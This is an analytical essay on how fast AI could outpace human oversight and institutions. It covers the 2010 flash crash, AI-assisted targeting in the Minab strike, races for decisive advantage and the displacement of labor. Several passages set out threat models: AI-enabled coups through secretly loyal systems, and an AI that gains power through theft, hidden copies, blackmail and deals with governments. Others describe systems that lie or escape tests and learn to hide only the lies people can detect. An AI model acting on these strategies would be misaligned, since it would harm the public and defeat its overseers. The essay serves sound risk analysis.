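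AI models produce text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists GPT-6 Astra at 67 tokens per second, Gemini 4 Carbon at 89 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 94. These speeds equal roughly 3,000 to 4,200 words a minute, or 25 to 35 times the typist's speed. The fastest model listed, Celeris-1, reaches 1,581 tokens per second, though very fast models tend to be less capable.

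A model that produces text quickly can still take a long time to finish a task. At its highest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 reasons for more than ten minutes before it starts to answer. *GPT-6 Astra* estimates that OpenAI's model needs roughly 40 minutes for each task in a test of computer use, and reports that it succeeds on 72.6% of them. Some of those tasks might not take a person much longer. AI models do think faster than people, but the size of their advantage varies by task.

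If a future system thought 50 times faster than a person at every kind of task, it could do 50 weeks' worth of human thinking during a one-week safety review. Zheng and Meister compare humans in such a world to snails, whose senses are good enough for a garden, where little happens quickly, but not for crossing a highway.

### Reaction distance

Writing for AI Impacts, Katja Grace bases an argument about loss of control on a similar picture. A car's stopping distance includes the distance it travels before the driver reacts and the distance it travels while braking. At 100 kilometers per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 meters before touching the brake pedal, and even perfect brakes would not shorten that distance.

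Grace claims that advancing AI may make technology and society change very quickly. People need time to make choices that are better than random, because they have to spot a problem while it is small, understand it, and change course if their first response fails. If events move fast enough, humans could hardly be involved, and Grace thinks a future that humans don't help choose would probably be bad by human standards.

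The harm a delay does depends on how fast the problem grows. Suppose a problem doubles every month and people take three months to respond. By then it is eight times as large. If it doubles every week, it grows about 8,000-fold in the same three months. In general it grows by a factor of 2^(D/T), where D is the delay and T the doubling time, so halving the doubling time squares the factor. Real problems rarely double for that long, because a computer worm runs out of machines to infect and a fraud runs out of victims. Even so, faster growth can easily make a late response useless when it would otherwise have helped.

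The last step of Grace's argument is the weakest. A system that reliably pursued what people want could make good choices without consulting them every time. But people would have to get its goals right beforehand, because they would have little chance to correct them later.

### From one overseer to a parliament

An individual overseer has the shortest delay but also the least capacity. At 90 tokens per second, one model produces about 240,000 words in an hour. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 17 hours to read that, and a company may run thousands of copies at once. Overseers therefore read samples or summaries, or let other AI systems do the first reading, and they work only part of the day.

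A company can act on more information than one person can, but its people have to agree on what that information means. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing sent airlines guidance about a week later and began work on a software fix, but had not released it when another 737 MAX crashed the following March. US regulators grounded the aircraft three days later. Boeing had strong reasons to get this right. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, cites an estimate of $20 billion in direct costs to the company.

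Legislatures are even slower, partly because they are supposed to hear from everyone affected. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add rules for a kind of system that the original text barely covered. The act entered into force in August 2024, with most of its obligations set to apply later.

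| Delay | Actual length | Equivalent for a system thinking 50 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A driver's reaction | 1.5 seconds | 75 seconds |
| An overseer's night's sleep | 8 hours | 17 days |
| A safety review | 1 week | 50 weeks |
| First 737 MAX crash to US grounding | 4.5 months | 18 years |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 3.3 years | 164 years |

Institutions can sometimes avoid these delays. Carlsmith notes that people can make some decisions quickly, such as recalling a product. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days once a second crash had removed most of the doubt about the danger. In March 2020, Congress passed a pandemic relief package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency. In both cases the danger was obvious, and the institutions already knew how to ground planes or send out money. If an AI system failed in an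 unfamiliar way, the danger might not be obvious and institutions might not know how to respond.

A company or army in a hurry will also be tempted to cut delays in the wrong way, by shortening the human check, because by Amdahl's law that check takes up most of the remaining time once machines have sped up everything else.

### Fewer rounds of correction

Alignment work faces the same time pressure because it has so far relied heavily on trial and error. Researchers train a model, find that it behaves badly in some situation, work out why, and try to fix it. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for useful failures in which a fairly weak system lies to people, escapes from a test environment or gains access it should not have, and people catch it. He wants these to come early, while systems are still easy to control. If highly capable systems arrive very soon after the first serious warning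 shots, researchers and governments will not have absorbed the evidence before they need it.

Suppose a full round of correction, including retraining and testing, takes six months. A three-year takeoff allows six rounds, and a six-month takeoff allows one. If each round removed half of the remaining faults, six rounds would leave about 2% of the original faults and one would leave 50%. Using AI researchers might shorten each round, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the AI's account of what it had fixed.

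Engineers in other fields have often had many more chances to learn from failure than this. Aircraft became safe over decades and many crashes, each of which did limited damage. Carlsmith thinks a power-seeking AI system would be more like an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain the further it spreads. The world could not withstand many errors of that kind, so the early, harmless ones are especially valuable to learn from.

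A slow takeoff would allow more rounds of correction, but Carlsmith does not think it would solve the problem, and his reasons are good. Developers may notice a fault without knowing how to repair it. If they penalize a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which misbehavior people will catch, so warning shots could become rarer even if the systems' goals had not improved. Some developers would carry on despite the warnings, for profit or for fear of losing to a rival. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, which was still getting worse when he wrote, although scientists had first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s.

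### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

In financial markets, machines already act much faster than the people responsible for them. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell almost 1,000 points, to about 9% below the previous day's close, and recovered most of the loss within the hour. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account almost five months later.

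According to the regulators, markets were already nervous when a large investment firm started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when recent trading volume was higher, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began passing them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The contract's price fell more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.

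At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds because they had calculated that further orders could cause an excessive price jump. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased, more buyers had come in, and the price began to recover.

No committee can meet in five seconds, and a trader can hardly understand what is happening in that time. But people at the exchange had chosen the conditions for a pause long before, when they had plenty of time to think. This gave them some control over a process they could not follow.

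After the pause, futures began to recover, but many individual stocks kept falling, and some shares traded for a penny while others went for $100,000. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, which was possible because a trade is a record that people can reverse. The regulators' report did not settle the causes of the crash, which had lasted only minutes. Authorities were still revising their account five years later, in 2015, when US prosecutors charged a trader working from his parents' house in London with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

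### The school in Minab

AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war is a harder case, because the facts are disputed and nobody can undo a missile strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israel opened the war on February 28 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help identify and rank targets. On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) gives a figure of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

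In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officials who described the internal investigation to Bloomberg.

*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, summarizes an account in which the site had once belonged to a military compound and the main targeting database still listed it as one. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, but they all started from the same wrong label and had neither a reason to doubt it nor time to look for one.

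The officials think speed contributed. After diplomatic talks collapsed, planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. Staff had needed hours to prepare target lists in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team had looked at the site.

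Palantir says it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also reports this statement. IBTimes Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* reports that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, told the BBC that responsibility always remains with the military.

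Former military officials gave a similar account in March in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. On this view, more AI might have prevented the strike on the school, because software that compared old and new satellite images or searched the internet could have found the school.

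The case only partly supports the argument from speed. A slow process had failed for years to correct the wrong label. Politicians, not software, set the deadline. People under pressure also make such mistakes without AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Nobody outside the Pentagon has error rates for the other targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fast process was worse per strike than a slow one.

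But the faster pace did increase the harm that a familiar mistake could do. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators now have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review each target and that mistakes will follow. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, said that many past casualties came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He thought that checking the result of a decision afterwards mattered more than whether a human or a machine made it.

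At more than 1,000 targets a day, hundreds of strikes may follow before anyone confirms what the first one hit. Unlike the futures exchange, the Pentagon had no rule for this situation. Brian Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, points out that no rule requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

### Faster defenses, slow factories and the value of steering

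Several objections apply to Grace's argument, some of which she lists herself. One is that AI speeds up the detection of dangers as well as the dangers. Carlsmith likewise expects that a world with powerful AI would have much better means of detecting and containing it, including AI systems. After Minab, to take a small example, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found anomalies.

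This is a serious objection, and AI tools that help people decide faster could strengthen it. But quicker detection only shortens the first part of the delay. If an alarm sounds within a second and a person must then approve the response, the response still has to wait for that person. A defender can automate the response too, as the futures exchange did. This works well when the danger has a simple sign, such as a sudden price move, and a false alarm does little harm. A false alarm that stops trading for five seconds meets that condition, but one that shuts down a hospital network or triggers fire at a suspected attacker does not. Defenses are also often added only after something has gone wrong, as Palantir's tools were after the strike.

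Another objection is that the physical world remains slow. Carlsmith notes that chip factories cost billions of dollars, much of science depends on laboratories and experiments, and large building projects are hard to hide. An AI system that needed new factories would therefore have to wait, and people would have time to notice. I expect this to matter a great deal for anything that requires new industry.

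The time needed to build things matters much less for harms that use what already exists. Stealing money, breaking into computers and copying software require no construction, and the missiles that struck Iran were in stock before Maven set the order for their use. Waiting is also only a small disadvantage for a system that thinks fast. During the two years it takes to build a factory, a system thinking 50 times faster than people would have the equivalent of a century to plan.

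The most basic objection is that civilizations may not need deliberate steering to survive. Societies have survived most technological changes without anyone directing them, because prices shift, customers leave, courts award damages and people copy what works. If civilizations can rely on these adjustments, losing the ability to steer would matter less than Grace supposes.

Societies have adjusted to some changes without a plan, as they did to the telephone, and have managed others deliberately. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain refrigerants and spray-can gases threatened the ozone layer, and countries agreed to limit them in 1987. Governments still had time to save the ozone layer after those 13 years because the damage built up slowly. Unplanned adjustment also takes time. A lawsuit takes years, and customers cannot abandon a dangerous product until they have seen what it does. If AI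 compressed decades of change into a few years, both kinds of adjustment would fall behind.

AI Impacts adds that the argument seems to justify alarm about many technologies, most of which proved manageable, and that anyone predicting humanity's destruction should face a high burden of proof. Both points count against treating speed alone as proof of catastrophe. They count less against the narrower claim that faster change leaves people fewer chances to correct mistakes. That claim assumes only that people will take roughly as long to respond as they do now.

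## How a short lead can become lasting dominance over slower rivals

Slow reactions endanger companies and countries as well as individuals, because a faster rival can use the time to get further ahead. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which an actor has when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). The holder might be too cautious or too ethical to use the advantage, or might try and fail, but everyone else would still depend on its restraint.

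### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose AI capability doubles every T months and the runner-up is L months behind. The leader has completed L/T more doublings, so its AI is 2^(L/T) times as capable.

| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
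| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

If capability here means software efficiency, a rival can make up for a factor of 1.4 by using 40% more chips. To make up for a factor of 64, it would need 64 times as many chips, which nobody could build quickly.

The doubling time may also change during the takeoff. In the earlier example with r = 2, doublings take 4 months, then 2.8, then 2, and so on. If a rival starts down the same path six months late, the leader is about three times ahead when the rival starts. Seven months later, the leader has completed ten doublings and the rival only two, so the gap is more than 200-fold. If r is below 1, a six-month lead gives a smaller and smaller advantage over time.

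### Leads that shrink by themselves

This arithmetic assumes that the lead stays the same length in months, which it may not. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI merely repeated the Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead had probably been enough for dominance during and after the Industrial Revolution. At the higher speed, the equivalent lead would be between four months and three years, and leads of that length are fairly common.

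In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of his argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals gain access to 30 new ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rivals gain access to 300 new ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas give a lead of less than four months.

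He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp, three seconds apart. If each relies on its own engine, they stay three seconds apart while the distance between them grows. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

When the lead (L) shrinks in proportion to the doubling time (T), L/T stays the same, and so does the leader's relative advantage. A six-month lead with yearly doublings becomes a two-week lead with monthly doublings, and the leader is still only 1.4 times ahead. The 64-fold advantage therefore requires the leader to make most of its progress in private.

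AI companies in 2026 learn from published research and from one another's products, but they also keep their best models to themselves for months. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to become dominant. He still thinks dominance is more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth, because leaks and spying may not speed up as much as the research does.

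### A country that outgrows the rest

A country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by growing faster than everyone else. Economies now grow roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Forethought, a research organization, argues that once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, a country could turn its output into more labor, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would keep rising. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

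In the simplest version of the model, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy. Suppose one of two isolated economies starts out twice as large as the other. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown by only about 80%, and the larger is 11 times its size. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it is about 101 times the size of the smaller.

Real economies trade, however, and countries that trade freely grow more as a single economy would. The US produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got the technology at once, the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow the US, so a leader would first need more than half of world output. Forethought considers this plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the US to about 70%. (Raising American output from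 a third of everyone else's to eight thirds gives roughly that figure.) The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, so a sudden break with trading partners would be expensive for the leader too. If the US lost access to the Dutch company ASML, which makes essential chipmaking machines, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. But if output were doubling every year, the leader could recover from even a large loss fairly soon. It could also cut ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms of trade.

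Forethought treats copying as a more serious obstacle. It concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. An alliance of democracies might withhold technology from authoritarian countries, or a China-led bloc might withhold it from others. A government answerable to exporters and voters would find it much harder to withhold technology from friendly countries.

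### Superweapons and nuclear deterrence

A country that did not want to wait for its economy to grow could use its lead to develop weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. A state with what the paper calls subnuclear dominance could subdue its opponents without disabling their nuclear forces, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure or with a new generation of drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could disable those forces as well. It might track every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or build a missile defense good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike.

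The second degree is much harder to reach. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them (summarized in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Two guests interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez say near-certainty of success is extremely hard to achieve because no country can test a first strike on the actual target. A strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 200 warheads would leave ten, enough to destroy several cities. The guests consider cyberattacks on the links between leaders and their weapons more plausible than attacks on deep bunkers.

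Deterrence may therefore protect slower states that have nuclear weapons from conquest for some time, but it does little to stop a faster rival from outgrowing them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most others without a powerful ally have no comparable protection from a state with military dominance below the nuclear level.

### Seizing a government from within

Paul Christiano accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight the US government if it could take it over through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". Small groups have often gained control of much larger organizations.

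Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how AI could make this easier. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order. A leader who replaced them with AI systems would no longer need their consent. The study describes three conditions that would make a coup more likely:

- The systems openly obey one person. For example, a military might train robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first.
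- The systems are secretly loyal to someone. A chief executive could tell the company's AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after.
- A few people have exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, designing weapons or planning political strategy.

A technical lead makes the second and third of these more dangerous. If one project is far ahead, an army may have to buy from it, and nobody else may have the skill to check what it sells. The lead also makes hacking easier, especially if one company's AI has designed most of the army's software and the same flaw appears throughout. A coup would not require control of the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep the rest from intervening.

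A company could also build its own armed force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its research, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories staffed by robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the factories to make small drones to use against officials. Today such a project would require thousands of people, some of whom would reveal it.

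This scenario requires AI far beyond what existed when Forethought wrote it, as well as capable robots and a government that lets a private company acquire enormous industrial power. A head of state has an easier path, since the army already follows their orders. Coups also don't require new weapons. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though very few in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An automated army would remove that protection unless its designers built in a replacement.

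Competition between AI companies reduces the danger of a coup, but even with several leading companies, an official or executive might misuse a military's AI systems to seize power. If this happened in the country that led the world in AI, the people behind the coup could inherit its lead over everyone else.

### An AI system as the winner

The leader could also be the AI system itself. People usually connect this possibility with a fast takeoff, but a system might also gain the advantage during a slower one, as the title of Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) indicates.

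A system without an army would first need resources. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it could copy North Korea, which has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. It could keep copies of itself in scattered data centers and blackmail people with stolen messages. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could also send its code to weak but ambitious governments and offer to help them dominate the world. If they accepted, these slower countries would be helping the system gain power over them.

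*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) argues that slow factories and experiments would also hold back an AI's attempt at world domination. It adds that the AI would need permits and lawyers, and could not ignore the law until it was strong enough to resist governments. In the comments, a reader raised Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI orders proteins by mail and uses them to build microscopic machines within days. The author replied that a laboratory can mail only a small amount, and that producing enough for a military advantage would take equipment and time.

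Here too, slow construction matters less to a system that, like the leader of a coup, gains power over factories, armies and officials that already exist. Human allies could provide any permits it needed.

### What lets rivals catch up

Several things can close a gap before it becomes permanent, and imitation is probably the most important. Japan and later China grew much faster than the US in the 20th century partly because they could adopt technology that others had already invented. AI companies also copy one another. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, competitors got a useful hint about how to reproduce it from a single graph of its performance. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its outputs.

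Rivals could catch up even faster by stealing the leader's secrets. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, spying on most AI companies would take only an unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or the iPhone. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that theft might become harder once AI systems replace human researchers, because no people will know the important secrets and spies will have nobody to bribe and no research job to take. The commenter also expects a project deep in an intelligence explosion to be hard to hack. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a sizeable head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

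Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give rivals a more reliable way to keep up. As of December 2026, the best of them come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed models on sale, and further behind the leading companies' unreleased models. At today's pace, a country that relies on open-weight models is at a disadvantage but still has useful AI. If capability doubled every month, the same delay could leave it with AI dozens of times less capable than the leader's.

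The spread of models makes it less likely that one group will have overwhelming power, but it also gives more groups enough power to do serious damage. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* expects similar abilities to reach other companies and eventually open models, and points out that a smaller group could then disrupt a country at a critical moment.

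Suppliers can also hold a leader back, since ASML's machines and the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan are hard to replace. Forethought adds that American AI companies would want to work with factories, workers and raw materials around the world. For example, AI systems might instruct workers in an existing German factory on how to make better robots. The first robots would then be in Germany, and the next generation they built might be there too.

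Rivals can also combine to outgrow the rest. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares of the economy formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to join. But this risk would matter less to countries with a common ideology, and hardly at all to a single country, whose government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

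### Why a laggard might strike first

A trailing country that expects the gap to widen has its best chance of stopping the leader early. An opponent with a six-month lead might be 1.4 times ahead this year and 64 times ahead after the doubling time falls to a month. The case for acting early predates AI. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

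Hendrycks and colleagues think that the same fear could keep the peace. A state's rivals have reason to sabotage its attempt to build superintelligence, because they may die if it loses control of the system and will be at its mercy if it keeps control. The state knows this, so it may not start the project. The researchers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival could start by spying, then quietly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply, and bomb the building only as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that protection is impractical, since an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

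The scheme would work only if each side knew what the other was doing and they roughly agreed on what would justify an attack, neither of which is easy. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a rival that sees only released models might also discover the gap late, when it had little time to choose a limited response. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the scheme against its critics and argue that superpowers would not stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead.

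Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war is the likely outcome. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, cyberattacks might not work, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Either one seems unlikely to start a nuclear war over computers that appear to be doing nothing harmful. But leaders might accept the risk, as the US did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion. They might also be drawn into a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a likely place for the two countries to fight.

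The "triple risk" in their title is that a race may lead to war, that the country that starts it may lose, and that everyone may lose control of the AI because the competitors neglect safety. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would tolerate a 10% or higher chance of losing control rather than fall behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times as high, and people in countries outside the race would bear it too.

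Whether the race exists is disputed. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the US to superintelligence, and that most talk of a race has come from American sources. China could still start racing if it came to believe that the US was.

### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries are unable to compete to build the most capable AI. American companies make the most capable models, and their closest rivals are Chinese. According to Forethought, as of April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test.

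Before the Industrial Revolution, the last comparable transition, most economies grew at similarly slow rates. Then the industrializing countries pulled away, in what historians call the Great Divergence. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* reports that income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. A growth difference of only about 0.7 percentage points a year, sustained for more than two centuries, produced that change. If AI gave the leading countries an advantage of ten points a year, their income relative to other countries would grow fivefold in about 17 years.

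The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and finds clear leaders in investment, performance and adoption. It presents American dominance as a goal and exporting the technology as one way to reach it. Exports would give other countries useful AI, but buyers would depend on a supplier that could later raise prices or cut them off.

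Hendrycks and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the work, national power will depend less on population and more on how many advanced chips a country has and how good its AI is, because a country will be able to buy chips to do work that now requires people. This would hurt populous, poor countries, whose main advantage in trade is often cheap labor. They also propose licensing and tracking every high-end chip to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. Such a system could also give the licensing country a say over who can build a data center in Nairobi or Dhaka.

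Access to chips would not be enough without electricity, internet connections and people who know how to use the systems. For example, even a free model is of limited use to a clinic with unreliable power. More than two billion people have no internet access, and in low-income countries only about a quarter of the population is online. Models also tend to work worse in languages with little written text to train on.

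Countries without a leading AI developer still have some things to bargain with. The leaders depend on companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan. Other countries have minerals, energy, factories, customers or workers, which AI companies will want as long as robots are scarce. If several AI companies compete to supply a German factory, its owners may keep most of the gains, which Germany can tax, but a sole supplier can charge monopoly prices.

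Governments can also make legal demands. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even while scientists disagree about how large that risk is. A country without a frontier developer could press that claim against a country that has several, but would have difficulty enforcing it against a superpower.

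Economic leverage is stronger than a legal claim but may not last. Forethought cites a rough estimate from 2025 that a humanoid robot costs about $18 for each hour it runs, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A robot can't compete on cost with a garment worker in Bangladesh at $18 an hour, but it might at $1. By then, a leader could also have learned to make the parts and machines it now buys from others. Countries that want a share of the gains, or a say in how fast the leaders go, will probably get better terms while the leaders still need to buy from them.

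## How people and other living things could be displaced without an attack

Most people in the leading countries work for a living, and companies and governments listen to them partly because they need that work. If machines did it for less, people could lose their income and influence without anyone attacking them. A growing number of machines could also use up the land and energy that people and other species depend on, and disrupt the mild climate they need.

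### When a day's work no longer buys a day's food

Training a human expert takes years, while anyone with enough computing power can quickly start another copy of an AI system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons investors will favor companies that run on AI. Once several suppliers sell similar systems, competition pushes the price of AI work down toward the cost of running the systems. An employer then has little reason to pay a person more for the same result.

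Economists often answer this worry with comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can design 100 machine parts or check 100 invoices in an hour, while a person can design one part or check ten invoices. The AI needs six minutes to check ten invoices, and it could design ten parts in that time. The person gives up only one part to check the same ten invoices. Both sides can therefore gain if the person checks the invoices and the AI designs the parts.

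But nobody will pay the person more for those ten invoices than six minutes of AI time costs. Suppose AI time starts at $100 an hour and becomes ten times cheaper every year, while a day's food costs $5.

| Years elapsed | Price of an hour of AI time | Highest possible hourly wage | Pay for a ten-hour day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 | $10 | $100 |
| 1 | $10 | $1 | $10 |
| 2 | $1 | $0.10 | $1 |

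After about 16 months, a day's wages no longer buy a day's food. If the price of AI time halved each year, this would take more than four years. At ten cents an hour, the worker and the employer can still both gain from trade, but the worker can't live on the wage. Comparative advantage guarantees only that people do no worse by trading than by living on what they already own, so it gives some protection to a farmer but none to a tenant with no savings. In practice, employers may not hire people even at that wage, because a desk and a supervisor cost more than ten cents an hour.

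The weak point of this example is its assumption that AI time is available in any quantity at its running cost. If chips were scarce, companies would save them for the most valuable work. AI time would then cost far more than the electricity behind it, and people could keep well-paid jobs doing the rest. This is a good reason to expect wages to hold up for a while. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, even expects that more people might work in factories during the first years of an automation boom, while machines are still scarce. But Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model, inspired by work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. So rising wages early in a takeoff would not prove that workers were safe.

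Machines could take over physical work soon after office work. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labor would pay for itself in six weeks. Spread over three years of continuous use, its purchase price comes to about $1.14 an hour.

The economist Wassily Leontief expected machines to replace workers as they had replaced horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. A horse could still pull a cart in 1960, and so still had a comparative advantage in something, but the work rarely covered the cost of its feed and stable. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike horses, can own property and vote.

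History also gives some reason for doubt, because labor's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, through electrification and the arrival of computers. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, explain that earlier machines took over only particular tasks, which left people free to move into more complex ones. For example, people using calculators still had to know what to calculate. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, including the new tasks that appear, the old pattern is a poor guide to what happens next.

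### Shares, taxes and a taste for human work

People could live well without high wages if they received some of the machines' output in another way. For example, customers might keep paying for some work, such as singing or babysitting, because a human does it. In a large economy, a small preference of this kind would be enough. If output grew a hundredfold and buyers spent 1% of it on human work, people would together earn as much as the whole economy produces today. But the buyers would have to be people with money, because AI-run firms would not need such services.

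Bostrom argued that owning even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would be a fortune. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, replies that a tiny share may buy very little if food stays scarce and richer buyers bid for the same resources. Pueyo mentions the role of biofuels in recent famines, when fuel producers and hungry people competed for crops.

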